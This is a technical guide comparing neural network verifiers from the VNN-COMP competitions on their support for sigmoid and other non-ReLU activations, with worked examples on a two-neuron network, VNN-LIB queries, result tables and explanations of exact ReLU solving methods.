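# Comparing formal verifiers for neural networks: support for shallow networks and non-ReLU activation functions

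## What a verifier is asked to prove

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the use of mathematical reasoning to prove facts about programs. It aims to show that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in some region. Engineers usually test a network on a large collection of inputs, but testing cannot show that the requirement holds across the whole region. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) points out that the input space is effectively infinite. A network that does well on the sampled points may still fail between them.

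A program that attempts such a proof is a *verifier*. Developers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools for the latest edition. Developers wrote many verifiers for networks whose neurons apply the ReLU, a function whose graph is two straight lines. A well-regarded verifier may therefore not support a network whose neurons apply a smooth, S-shaped function, however small the network is.

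### Neurons, layers and activation functions

A neuron takes numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight, and sums the results along with a constant called the bias: $z = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the *activation function*, to $z$. Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and a network is a chain of layers, each taking the outputs of the one before. The last layer is the output layer, which often has no activation function. Every layer between the input and the output layer is a *hidden layer*.

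Four activation functions matter here.

| Activation | Formula | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, z)$ | flat up to zero, then a straight line of slope 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | $z$ if $z \ge 0$, otherwise $\alpha z$, with a small fixed $\alpha$ such as 0.01 | two straight lines, both rising |
| Sigmoid | $s(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ | smooth S from 0 to 1 |
| Tanh | $(e^z - e^{-z})/(e^z + e^{-z})$ | smooth S from −1 to 1 |

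ReLU and leaky ReLU are *piecewise linear*, meaning their graphs consist of finitely many straight pieces. The graphs of sigmoid and tanh have no straight segments. Tanh is a scaled and shifted sigmoid, since $\tanh(z) = 2s(2z) - 1$, where $s$ is the sigmoid function.

A *shallow* network, strictly, has one hidden layer, but authors use the word more loosely and do not all count layers the same way. In the VNN-COMP 2026 report, the designers of one image benchmark call their two- and three-layer transformers "relatively shallow", although a transformer is far more intricate than a plain chain of layers. The same report describes the networks in safeNLP, a sentence-classification benchmark, as having "two fully-connected layers". One of these is the output layer, so the safeNLP networks are shallow in the strict sense, with a single hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons.

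### A network small enough to check by hand

The running example is the function

$$y = s(x_1 + x_2) - s(x_1 - x_2),$$

where $s$ is the sigmoid and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The property to prove is that $y$ never exceeds 0.5. As a network it has one hidden layer of two neurons, all biases zero, and an output neuron that subtracts one hidden value from the other:

```
x1 ----(+1)----> h1 = s(x1 + x2) ----(+1)----+
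   \(+1)    /                                |
      \   /                                  |
        X                                    +---> y = h1 - h2
      /   \                                  |
   /(+1)    \                                |
x2 ----(-1)----> h2 = s(x1 - x2) ----(-1)----+
```

This property can be checked by hand. Raising $x_2$ raises the first term and lowers the second, so $y$ is largest on the edge $x_2 = 1$. There $y = s(x_1 + 1) - s(x_1 - 1)$, which is the sigmoid's increase over an interval of length 2. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, so it increases most over the interval centred there, from −1 to 1. The maximum is therefore $s(1) - s(-1) \approx 0.731 - 0.269 = 0.462$, and the property holds with a margin of about 0.038.

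A verifier has to reach the same verdict by a general procedure that doesn't use this shortcut. Whether it succeeds depends largely on how tightly it can bound the sigmoid.

### The question in general form

A verification problem has three parts: a region $\mathcal{X}$ of inputs, a network $f$, and a set $\mathcal{Y}$ of acceptable outputs. In the notation of Liu and colleagues the verifier must decide whether

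$$x \in \mathcal{X} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}.$$

In the example, $\mathcal{X}$ is the square $[-1,1]^2$ and $\mathcal{Y}$ is all values up to 0.5. Terminology varies between papers. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls the two conditions together a specification, while people from program verification call them the precondition and postcondition.

The commonest property is *local robustness*, which belongs to classifiers. A classifier gives every class a score and picks the highest. Take an input $x_0$ that the network classifies correctly as class $i^*$, and let each coordinate move by at most $\epsilon$:

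$$\mathcal{X} = \{x : \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}, \qquad \mathcal{Y} = \{y : y_{i^*} > y_j \text{ for all } j \ne i^*\}.$$

The network is robust at $x_0$ if the correct class has the highest score everywhere in that box. One 2026 competition benchmark tests this property on small colour photographs with $\epsilon = 2/255$, a change a viewer would hardly notice. The region need not be a cube around a data point. In safeNLP, a language model turns a sentence's paraphrases into vectors, and the region is the smallest box in a 30-dimensional space that contains them.

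### Proven, violated, unknown

Once a verifier starts working on a problem, the run can end in four ways. *Proven* means that no input in the region breaks the condition. *Violated* means that at least one does, and the result should include such an input as a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it once. *Unknown* means that the tool stopped without a verdict, and *timeout* means that it reached the time limit first.

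Papers often treat unknown results and timeouts as one outcome. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) treats a verifier as a function with three values: 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for anything inconclusive. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives each query 45 seconds of search with α,β-CROWN, the tool that won VNN-COMP 2026, and counts a query that overruns as unknown. Between 1% and 5% of queries overran in the main experiments, depending on the data set. That percentage depends on the time limit as much as on the tool, which is why VNN-COMP defines an *instance* as one network, one property and one time limit. A *benchmark* is a set of related instances.

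A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proven, and *complete* if it always decides the property, given enough time. All the methods that Liu and colleagues survey are sound, but some are incomplete because approximation greatly reduces computation. Suppose a quick, rough calculation correctly shows that the output of the example network stays below 0.6. This doesn't settle whether it stays below 0.5, so a sound verifier must return "unknown" or calculate more precisely.

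When a bound is too loose to prove a property, a verifier usually turns to *branch and bound*. It splits the problem into parts, bounds each part separately, and splits again wherever the bound is still too loose. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes this as the way to make incomplete bounding methods complete. The repeated splitting takes time, and complete verification is NP-hard even for piecewise linear networks, so no known method has a manageable running time in the worst case.

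A verification method can be sound in theory and still have an unsound implementation. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from VNN-COMP 2023 in which the verifier Marabou reported every instance of one transformer benchmark as proven. No other participant had a counterexample, and the results were only later found to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

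A property proved by a verifier can also fail in the running program, because most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, whereas computers round after each operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect on softsign, $x/(|x|+1)$, an S-shaped function that programmers use in place of the sigmoid because it takes less computation. Softsign never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at 15 and slightly less at an input slightly above 15. Rounding is not a practical concern for the example network, since its margin of 0.038 is far larger than rounding errors of around one part in ten million, but a proof is less trustworthy when the property holds by a very small margin.

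### Why a clean test proves nothing

A testing tool searches for inputs that break the property. If it finds one, that input disproves the property just as a verifier's counterexample would. If it finds none, the property may be true, or the search may have missed a counterexample. The same applies to *concolic testing* tools, which generate inputs by alternating concrete runs of the network with symbolic solving for a new input.

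The example shows how easily a search can miss a counterexample. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.46 makes the property false, because the maximum is 0.462. The inputs that violate it fill only about one part in 3,700 of the square, next to the point (0, 1). A test with a thousand random inputs would miss them all about three times in four.

Here a search that follows the slope of the function would find the sliver at once, but in larger networks such a search can miss counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks, some with sigmoid or tanh activations, to misclassify planted inputs while resisting the usual gradient-based attacks everywhere else. This produced 206 known counterexamples that those attacks do not find. Several verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, revealed bugs by reporting false proofs on these instances.

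Not every VNN-COMP entrant tries to prove properties. Several verifiers start with a quick search for counterexamples and attempt a proof only if they find none. SobolBox, a 2026 entrant, never attempts a proof. It samples the inputs, refines the most extreme outputs by optimisation, and may report that the property holds if none of the outputs it found comes near a violation. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox gave 204 of them in the main track, and nearly all may be right, but they are based on testing and not on proof.

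### The two files a verifier reads

Most current verifiers take a problem as two files. The network is in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that stores it as a graph of operators such as matrix multiplication, addition and sigmoid. The property is in VNN-LIB, a small text language for conditions on inputs and outputs. According to *Command-line interface*, from the documentation of the verifier NeVer2, the launch command takes an ONNX file, a VNN-LIB file and an optional time limit, so each command specifies one instance.

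VNN-LIB has a twist that catches newcomers. A file can only ask whether some input *satisfies* a list of conditions, so the user has to turn the property round by hand, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes. To prove that $y$ is at most 0.5, one asks for an input that makes it greater. In version 2.0 of the language, after a line giving the version, the example reads:

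```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0]  1.0))
(assert (>= X[0,1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0,1]  1.0))
(assert (>  Y[0,0]  0.5))
```

If the query is unsatisfiable, the property is proven, and any input that satisfies the query is a counterexample. Results tables therefore list proven properties as "unsat" and violated ones as "sat". The type `real` explicitly allows the tool to ignore rounding, which version 1.0 could not express.

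A more basic defect of version 1.0 was that it never fixed its syntax, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers ended up with mutually incompatible dialects. The new version has a formal grammar and comes with ready-made parsers. It also lets users put conditions on the values in hidden layers, but in both versions only the ONNX file specifies which operators and activation functions the network uses. The query above does not contain the word "sigmoid", so a tool can read it and still reject the accompanying ONNX file.

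### Three reasons why a tool may not take a network

"Not supported" in a table or an error message can mean three quite different things, and the remedy depends on which.

The method may be unable to handle the network. The verifier nnenum gets complete answers for ReLU networks by following sets of inputs through the layers, and its exactness depends on each neuron being linear on either side of zero. A sigmoid is curved, so nnenum would need a different method to handle it. Theory also gives some reason to expect difficulty with smooth activations. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) cites a proof that exact verification with arctan, another S-shaped function, is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This result applies only to exact verification, and approximate methods can still prove many properties of such networks.

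A verifier may also lack support for an activation function that its method could handle, because the program doesn't implement it. Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, is one example. Its team says it "currently supports" only ReLU networks. Bright works by bound propagation, which carries lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer. α,β-CROWN uses the same family of techniques and handles sigmoid and tanh, so someone could write the code to add other functions to Bright.

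The third possibility is that the tool cannot read the file. This used to be normal. *DNNV Demo*, which presents a tool for running different verifiers on the same problem, notes that the early verifiers Reluplex and Planet each had their own format. Standard formats have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. The VNN-LIB parser in Agate, another 2026 entrant, did not yet support strict inequality, so it could not have parsed the last line of the query above. Replacing `>` with `>=` fixes this. The query then covers outputs of 0.5 or more, and a proof that there are none also proves the original property.

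A verifier can also fail at a later stage of reading a network. According to *ONNX & VNNLIB Support*, the NNV toolbox converts a MATLAB network object into its own representation, and each such conversion is another step where an operator can be missing. The user can learn little from an error there about what the method could prove.

Until recently, the only way to learn what a verifier accepts was to read its documentation or try it. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announces a standard command that makes a verifier list its capabilities. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects these lists and lets users search them by ONNX operator. A search for the sigmoid operator shows which registered verifiers are currently listed as supporting it. If a verifier is missing from the results, its method may be unable to handle sigmoid, or the support may just not have been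 implemented. Finding out which requires looking at how the verifier works.

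## Which verifiers accept which networks

For a network with sigmoid neurons, α,β-CROWN is the first verifier to try and PyRAT the second. They are the only verifiers in the 2026 competition whose developers explicitly say they support sigmoids. Six other tools (vibecheck, NeuralSAT, NNV, n2v, CORA and ACT) reported proofs on a network that contains sigmoids, though their developers don't mention the function. Bright and nnenum are for ReLU networks. Marabou entered neither the 2025 nor the 2026 competition, and its current support is unconfirmed.

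Most of this evidence comes from the tools' developers. Ladner and colleagues reproduce descriptions of the thirteen tools that competed in 2026, each written by the tool's own team. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) does the same for the seven tools that competed the year before. Some descriptions list activation functions, some list only layer types, and several describe the algorithm without saying which networks it runs on.

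### What the developers state

In the table below, "not named" means that the developers' description doesn't specify yes or no. "Unconfirmed" means that neither a description nor a competition run settles the question. The entries come from the 2026 descriptions, except for PyRAT's completeness, which comes from Kaulen and colleagues. The sigmoid evidence column separates what developers name from what a competition run shows.

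| Tool | Layers and architectures | Activations named | Evidence for sigmoid | Complete? | Guarantee behind "proven" | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | convolutional, pooling, residual, recurrent, transformer, general graphs | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, trigonometric | description and run | not stated | proof | Gurobi for some problems |
| PyRAT | fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, transformer | ReLU, sigmoid, softmax, floor | description and run | for ReLU | proof, covering rounding on CPU | closed source, free for academic research |
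| vibecheck | not named | ReLU | run only | not stated | proof | Gurobi |
| NeuralSAT | not named | not named | run only | not stated | proof | Gurobi |
| NNV | fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, segmentation, graph networks | not named | run only | exact mode "when possible" | proof; probability in one mode | MATLAB |
| n2v | not named | not named | run only | exact mode, activations not named | proof; probability in one mode | none |
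| CORA | not named | not named | run only | not stated | proof | MATLAB |
| ACT | not named | not named | run only, with penalties | not stated | proof | none; Gurobi optional |
| nnenum | convolutional and other linear layers, some residual | ReLU | none | for ReLU | proof | none; Gurobi optional |
| Bright | fully connected, convolutional | ReLU | none | not stated | proof | Gurobi |
| Agate | most common ONNX operators | not named | none | by splitting inputs | proof | none; source on request |
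| SuperSimple | not named | not named | run only | no | proof | none |
| SobolBox | any, as a black box | any, as a black box | counterexamples only | no | none | none |
| Marabou | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |

Bright's description is the narrowest, covering only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU, but it slightly understates what Bright can load. Bright decided 122 of the 200 instances in cifar100, an image benchmark whose networks have residual connections (links that carry a layer's input past the next few layers) and batch normalisation, neither of which the description mentions.

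nnenum also supports only ReLU activations, but it can pass sets of values through any linear layer supported by ONNX Runtime, the standard program for running ONNX files. It may therefore accept some unusual convolutional networks that Bright does not, provided that every activation is a ReLU.

The α,β-CROWN team gives the longest list of functions. PyRAT's team gives a different list, which includes softmax, which turns a vector of scores into probabilities, and floor, which rounds down to a whole number, but not tanh, which is on α,β-CROWN's list. Neither list is presented as exhaustive, since one begins with "e.g." and the other ends with an ellipsis. PyRAT may still support tanh, so it is worth checking its documentation before ruling the tool out.

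The word "complete" needs more care than the rest of the table because no team in either report explicitly claims completeness for a sigmoid network. In 2025 PyRAT's developers wrote that, given enough time, it always reaches a true or false answer for ReLU networks. They did not say this about sigmoid networks, and their 2026 description leaves the sentence out. The nnenum team's completeness claim is also for ReLU networks. Agate's developer says that splitting the inputs can lead to complete verification, but doesn't name any activation functions.

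The last column lists what a user may need besides the tool. Gurobi is a commercial program for solving optimisation problems, and MATLAB is a commercial programming environment. The summary table in Ladner and colleagues shows no external licence for Bright and vibecheck, but the teams name Gurobi in their own descriptions, so users will probably need it. n2v has the easiest terms for users with neither licence. Its team rebuilt NNV in Python, replaced MATLAB with the free PyTorch library, and calls the result fully open-source.

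Developers also reuse their descriptions from one year to the next. The NeuralSAT entries for 2025 and 2026 point to the same commit, and nnenum's two entries list the same benchmarks. Either the submitted tools changed little or nobody updated the descriptions. Users should treat the table as a starting point and check the version they install.

### Claimed, implemented and demonstrated support

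A developer *claims* support by naming a function in a paper or description. The tool *implements* support if its released code contains a rule for that function. A run *demonstrates* support when the tool reaches a verdict on a network that contains the function. Claimed support doesn't always match demonstrated support. The α,β-CROWN team claims tanh, but tanh appears nowhere in the competition's overview of 25 benchmarks, so those entries don't demonstrate support for it. CORA's developers claim nothing about the sigmoid, but their tool solved every instance of a benchmark that includes it.

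That benchmark is dist_shift. Its network joins an image generator to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the property is that the classifier still recognises a digit after the generator has slanted it. The overview lists ReLU and sigmoid for this network. Three other benchmarks also bear on curved functions:

- nn4sys has eleven networks that replace parts of computer systems, such as a database index. The overview lists ReLU and sigmoid for the set as a whole.
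- ml4acopf has networks that predict settings for a power grid and then calculate how badly the prediction breaks physical limits. The predicting part uses only ReLU, and the calculation uses sigmoids, squares, sines and cosines.
- vit has two small image transformers with softmax.

The next table shows how many instances each tool reported as proven, with the benchmark size in brackets. A dash means the team did not enter the tool for that benchmark, and a zero means the team entered it but the results list no proven instances for it.

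| Tool | dist_shift (72) | nn4sys (194) | ml4acopf (69) | vit (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 64 | 194 | 62 | 123 |
| vibecheck | 64 | 184 | 60 | 111 |
| PyRAT | 64 | 163 | 34 | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 64 | 121 | 45 | 63 |
| n2v | 64 | 37 | 13 | 20 |
| NNV | 49 | 31 | 16 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 53 | 26 | 17 | 0 |
| CORA | 64 | 0 | – | – |
| ACT | 64 | – | – | 200 |
| nnenum | – | 22 | – | – |
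| Bright | – | – | – | – |

The table leaves out counterexamples because finding one requires no support for the activation function. SobolBox found all eight violations in dist_shift by running the network on chosen inputs, and this method would work for any function that ONNX Runtime can evaluate. To prove a property, however, a verifier needs a rule that bounds the sigmoid over a whole range of inputs.

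The strongest evidence is in the first column. Six tools (α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT, n2v and CORA) proved all 64 true instances of dist_shift and found all eight violations. For four of them, this result adds information missing from the developers' descriptions. The description of vibecheck mentions no activation other than ReLU, so a reader who relied on it would have ruled the tool out. The vibecheck team, which also maintains nnenum, wrote the tool in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. It received no penalty in the main track, but errors are penalized only if another result exposes them.

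The other columns need more careful reading, because a label that covers a whole benchmark can suggest support where there is none. According to the table, nnenum proved 22 instances of nn4sys, a benchmark with sigmoids, although its method cannot handle sigmoids. This is probably because not every network in the set contains one. Two of the eleven are plain fully connected networks for database indexes, and the other nine are more intricate. Ladner and colleagues don't state which networks contain sigmoids.

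CORA showed the reverse. It handled dist_shift perfectly but proved nothing in nn4sys, so the sigmoid alone can hardly have been the obstacle. Another operator, the size of the networks or the time limit may have stopped it. Agate's developer gives dynamic slicing as an example of such an operator. It selects a part of the network's data whose size depends on the input, and Agate could not load it, whatever the activation function.

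The table leaves out a fifth benchmark, yolo, because the overview may list sigmoid for it by mistake. The overview's row for yolo lists ReLU and sigmoid and gives the networks between 1 and 308 inputs, but the proposers describe an image with 3 × 52 × 52 = 8,112 values. The input figures match those for nn4sys almost exactly, so they look like a copying error, and "sigmoid" may have been copied from the wrong row too.

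ACT's results call for the most caution. It reported all 200 vit instances as proven, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed nearly every image for which a strong attack finds a counterexample, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. No other entrant produced a counterexample that contradicted ACT. Marabou's unsound results on a transformer benchmark in 2023 followed the same pattern. ACT may have better bounds than the competition winner, but its record on dist_shift is a reason for doubt. It found a valid counterexample for only one of that benchmark's eight violated instances and was penalized on the other seven. The competition gives the same penalty for a false proof as for a missing or invalid counterexample, so the totals don't show which of these errors ACT made.

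It is harder to tell from outside whether a verifier implements an operator than whether its developers claim support for it or have run the verifier on a network that uses it. Most teams link to public code, and most entries name the exact version that competed, so a user can search that version's code for the operator. The α,β-CROWN team publishes two versions, one only for reproducing the competition results, and asks everyone else to use the main one.

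### What "supports sigmoid" may mean

A verifier can accept a sigmoid network and run without error, yet be unable to prove much about it. The example network from the previous section shows why. It computes $y = s(x_1 + x_2) - s(x_1 - x_2)$ for inputs between −1 and 1, and the property to prove is that $y$ never exceeds 0.5.

The simplest way to bound it is interval arithmetic, which carries a lowest and a highest value through the network. Both sums lie between −2 and 2. The sigmoid never decreases, so both hidden values lie between $s(-2) \approx 0.119$ and $s(2) \approx 0.881$. The largest possible difference is then

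$$y \le 0.881 - 0.119 = 0.762.$$

This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. Interval arithmetic does not account for the fact that both neurons receive the same two inputs and cannot reach their opposite extremes together. A verifier that stopped here would still count as supporting sigmoid, because it has a sound rule for the function, but it would return "unknown".

Splitting the inputs fixes this. If we divide each input's range into ten equal parts and apply the same arithmetic to each of the resulting 100 small squares, the largest upper bound is 0.4996, which proves the property. This is easy with two inputs, but the network in dist_shift has 792, and dividing each into ten parts would make $10^{792}$ boxes. For such networks, a verifier needs tighter bounds on the sigmoid or must split the problem at the neurons instead of the inputs.

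The two teams that mention the sigmoid, PyRAT's and α,β-CROWN's, describe different ways of splitting a problem into smaller ones. PyRAT's developers describe splitting the inputs for small problems and splitting at the neurons for larger ReLU networks, but they don't mention splitting at sigmoid neurons. The α,β-CROWN team's GenBaB method extends branch and bound to curved functions in general. On the ml4acopf benchmark, which includes sigmoids and sines, α,β-CROWN proved 62 instances and PyRAT proved 34. The tools differ in many other ways, so GenBaB may account for only part of the gap.

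SuperSimple allows a closer comparison with α,β-CROWN because both compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA library. SuperSimple looks for a counterexample, then computes bounds for the whole input region, and gives up without splitting if they don't suffice. On two sigmoid benchmarks, it proved 53 of the 64 true instances in dist_shift and 17 in ml4acopf, while α,β-CROWN proved 64 and 62. The lack of splitting may not explain the whole difference, because SuperSimple also ran on a machine without a graphics processor. SuperSimple supports both benchmarks, but its bounds alone proved most of the true instances only in dist_shift.

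The distinction may not matter much for a small network. With few inputs, any verifier that can bound the sigmoid and split the inputs has a good chance of reaching a verdict, even with crude bounds.

### Answers weaker than a proof

Three of the tools can report a property as holding without having proved it. SobolBox, as the previous section described, never proves anything. On cgan, a benchmark of image-generating networks, the competition still counted nine of its "proven" results as correct, one more than the eight that α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT each proved. SobolBox also found ten counterexamples, compared with twelve for α,β-CROWN, and received two penalties. These numbers are consistent with SobolBox sampling two instances where the property was violated, finding no counterexample, and reporting the property as holding.

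NNV normally first searches for a counterexample with a fixed number of simulated runs. If it finds none, it computes sets that enclose all possible outputs, starting with coarse approximations and moving to finer ones, then to exact sets where possible. For large networks, it also has a probabilistic mode based on *conformal prediction*, which uses a sample of outputs to estimate a range that will contain a new output with a chosen probability. Unlike a proof, this result allows for exceptions. The n2v verifier has a similar mode.

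The competition's result tables do not separate these answers from proofs. They list SobolBox's answers as "verified" alongside other tools' results, and would list a probabilistic answer from NNV or n2v the same way. According to NNV's developers, only its probabilistic mode uses a graphics processor, so seeing one in use suggests that this mode is running. Anyone who needs a proof should check the mode before relying on the output.

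PyRAT's developers guarantee more than most, because they also account for rounding errors. According to their 2026 description, this guarantee applies only to runs on a CPU. PyRAT competed that year on a machine with a GPU, so the guarantee may not cover all of its competition results. For users who need this guarantee, a CPU is the better choice.

### Older tools still met in papers

Papers from around 2017 to 2021 compare their methods with verifiers that have since dropped out of the competition. The survey by Liu and colleagues remains a good guide to these early verifiers. Of the eighteen in its main table, ten accept only ReLU, one accepts ReLU and the maximum function, and three accept any piecewise linear function. Only the remaining four, MaxSens, Duality, Certify and DLV, accept smooth functions, and Certify works only for networks with one hidden layer. None of these four is both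 sound and complete. Early comparisons may have left out sigmoid networks because few tools accepted them.

| Tool | Activations | Method | Complete? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | ReLU | extends the simplex algorithm for linear programs | yes | history; its test properties are still in use |
| Neurify | ReLU | bounds written as formulas in the inputs, then splitting | unconfirmed | history |
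| Sherlock | ReLU | alternates local and global search for the output range | no | history |
| ERAN with DeepPoly | unconfirmed | encloses the reachable values layer by layer | unconfirmed | history as a competitor; its bounds live on |
| VeriNet | unconfirmed | combines reachable sets with search | unconfirmed | history |

None of the five entered the competition in 2025 or 2026. It is unconfirmed whether anyone still maintains them, so users should expect to check before installing one.

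Reluplex has had the most visible influence. The Reluplex paper defined ten properties for a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, and the competition still uses them as the acasxu benchmark. DeepPoly, the bounding method associated with ERAN, has influenced other tools. Bright's team cites it as one source of its bounds, and nnenum's developers reported in 2025 that they had added preliminary support for a similar method.

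In their survey, Liu and colleagues classify ERAN as an advanced version of AI2, an earlier tool that accepts any piecewise linear activation function. ERAN may accept more, since successors often do, but the survey doesn't list its activation functions. It doesn't list VeriNet's either, because VeriNet appears in the classification of methods but not in the main table.

The survey's table also describes its authors' own versions of the methods, reprogrammed for teaching, and some limits belong to those versions. One group of methods requires the set of acceptable outputs to be bounded, which the survey attributes to its code and not to the theory. Sherlock's entry allows only one output, though the survey shows how to work around this by adding layers to the network. Anyone using the table to decide what an original tool could load should check the original paper as well.

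### An order of lookup

A reader with a particular network can save time by checking things in this order.

1. **List every operator in the ONNX file.** A free viewer such as Netron shows them. The activation function is the usual obstacle, but slicing, reshaping or an unusual kind of pooling can also stop a tool.

2. **Match the activation functions to the tables.** If they are all ReLU, every verifier in the first table except Marabou has a record on such networks, and nnenum and PyRAT are the ones whose developers have claimed completeness. For sigmoid, start with α,β-CROWN, then try PyRAT, vibecheck or NeuralSAT. For tanh, only the α,β-CROWN team names the function. Leaky ReLU is less certain than it looks: the one 2026 benchmark listed with it, collins_aerospace, had six instances, all of them violated, so it demonstrated no proofs at all.

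3. **Check the licence and the machine.** Someone without Gurobi or MATLAB can try n2v, or SuperSimple if bounds without splitting may be enough. An academic user can also ask for PyRAT.

4. **Check the version to be installed.** The tool's documentation and the VNN-LIB Solver Database are better guides here than a competition report, which describes one version on one date. The property file matters too. In 2026 many tools still fell back on version 1.0 of VNN-LIB when they met something in 2.0 that they didn't recognise.

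5. **Run a small network whose answer is known.** The example network works well for sigmoid, with three different thresholds in the property file.

| Query | Correct answer | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an input with $y > 0.8$? | no (unsat) | an error means that the tool cannot read the file or lacks the operator |
| Is there an input with $y > 0.5$? | no (unsat) | "unknown" means that it can bound the sigmoid, but not tightly enough |
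| Is there an input with $y > 0.46$? | yes (sat), near the point (0, 1) | "unsat" means that its proofs cannot be trusted |

Interval arithmetic is enough for the first query, since it shows that $y$ stays below 0.762. The second requires tighter bounds or some splitting. The third has a true counterexample in a very small region, so it exposes tools that report a proof when they have only failed to find a counterexample. All three take minutes to set up, and they test the installed program directly rather than relying on its documentation.

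## Why exact ReLU solvers cannot take sigmoid networks

A ReLU network becomes a linear function once a solver fixes whether each neuron's input is positive or negative. Exact ReLU methods therefore split a verification problem into finitely many linear problems, which standard algorithms solve exactly. The sigmoid has no linear segments, so these methods cannot split a sigmoid network in the same way.

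### Case splitting with linear programs

With ReLU in place of the sigmoid, the example network computes

$$y = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) - \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2),$$

with both inputs still between −1 and 1. A neuron is *active* if its input is at least zero, in which case it passes the input on, and *inactive* otherwise, in which case it outputs zero. Two neurons make four cases. Within each case the output is a linear formula and the conditions are linear inequalities, so finding the largest output is a *linear program*.

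| First neuron | Second neuron | Output in this case | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | $2x_2$ | 2, at (1, 1) |
| active | inactive | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2, at (1, 1) |
| inactive | active | $x_2 - x_1$ | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

The maximum is exactly 2. The ReLU network therefore violates the property $y \le 0.5$, and the point (1, 1) is a counterexample.

A network with $n$ neurons has up to $2^n$ cases. Each aircraft network in the acasxu benchmark has 300 neurons, and so up to about $2 \times 10^{90}$ cases, so a practical solver has to avoid most of the splits. Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017) extends the simplex algorithm, the classic method for linear programs. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and at first lets the two vary independently. When simplex finds values that satisfy the linear constraints but break some ReLU, Reluplex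 repairs that pair. It splits on a neuron only after repeated repairs have failed.

Marabou, the 2019 successor to Reluplex, takes a similar approach and accepted any piecewise linear activation function when it was released. According to *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* (Grundt, Jurj and colleagues, 2022), Marabou postpones case splits as long as possible because many of them may turn out to be irrelevant to the property.

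### The same cases as binary variables

Another exact method hands the whole network to a mixed-integer solver, a program that optimises linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose that a neuron's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$. Then $h = \max(0, z)$ holds exactly when some $a \in \{0, 1\}$ satisfies

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1 - a).$$

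If $a = 1$, the last inequality becomes $h \le z$. Combined with $h \ge z$, this gives $h = z$, and since $h \ge 0$, $z$ is not negative. If $a = 0$, the third inequality forces $h = 0$, and since $h \ge z$, $z$ is not positive. The binary variable $a$ therefore records which case the neuron is in.

In the example both neurons have $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, so the first neuron's upper limits are $h_1 \le 2a_1$ and $h_1 \le x_1 + x_2 + 2(1 - a_1)$. The solver first lets $a_1$ and $a_2$ take fractional values, which gives a linear program whose maximum is an upper bound on $y$. It then fixes binary variables one at a time until the bound is tight enough to answer the verification question. A neuron whose input never changes sign needs no binary variable, so tight bounds on $z$ can reduce the number of binary variables before the search starts.

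### Following whole sets of inputs

nnenum and the exact mode of NNV belong to a family of methods that compute every output the network can produce. A common way to store the sets is the *star*, which Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025), in *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions*, define as

$$\{\, c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m : \alpha \in P \,\}.$$

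Here $c$ is a centre, the $v_j$ are direction vectors, and $P$ is a list of linear inequalities on the coefficients $\alpha_j$. The computation for the ReLU example runs as follows.

1. The input square is a star with centre (0, 0), directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both coefficients between −1 and 1.
2. The first layer's weights change the directions to (1, 1) and (1, −1). The inequalities stay the same.
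3. The first ReLU cuts the star along the line $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 0$ and sets the first coordinate to zero on the negative side. The second ReLU cuts both parts again, which leaves four stars.
4. The output weights turn each star into a range of values for $y$. Together the four ranges cover everything from −2 to 2.

The coefficients are still the original inputs, so the method can also recover every counterexample. Adding $y > 0.5$ to the star in which both neurons are active leaves the inputs with $x_2 > 0.25$ and $x_1 \ge x_2$.

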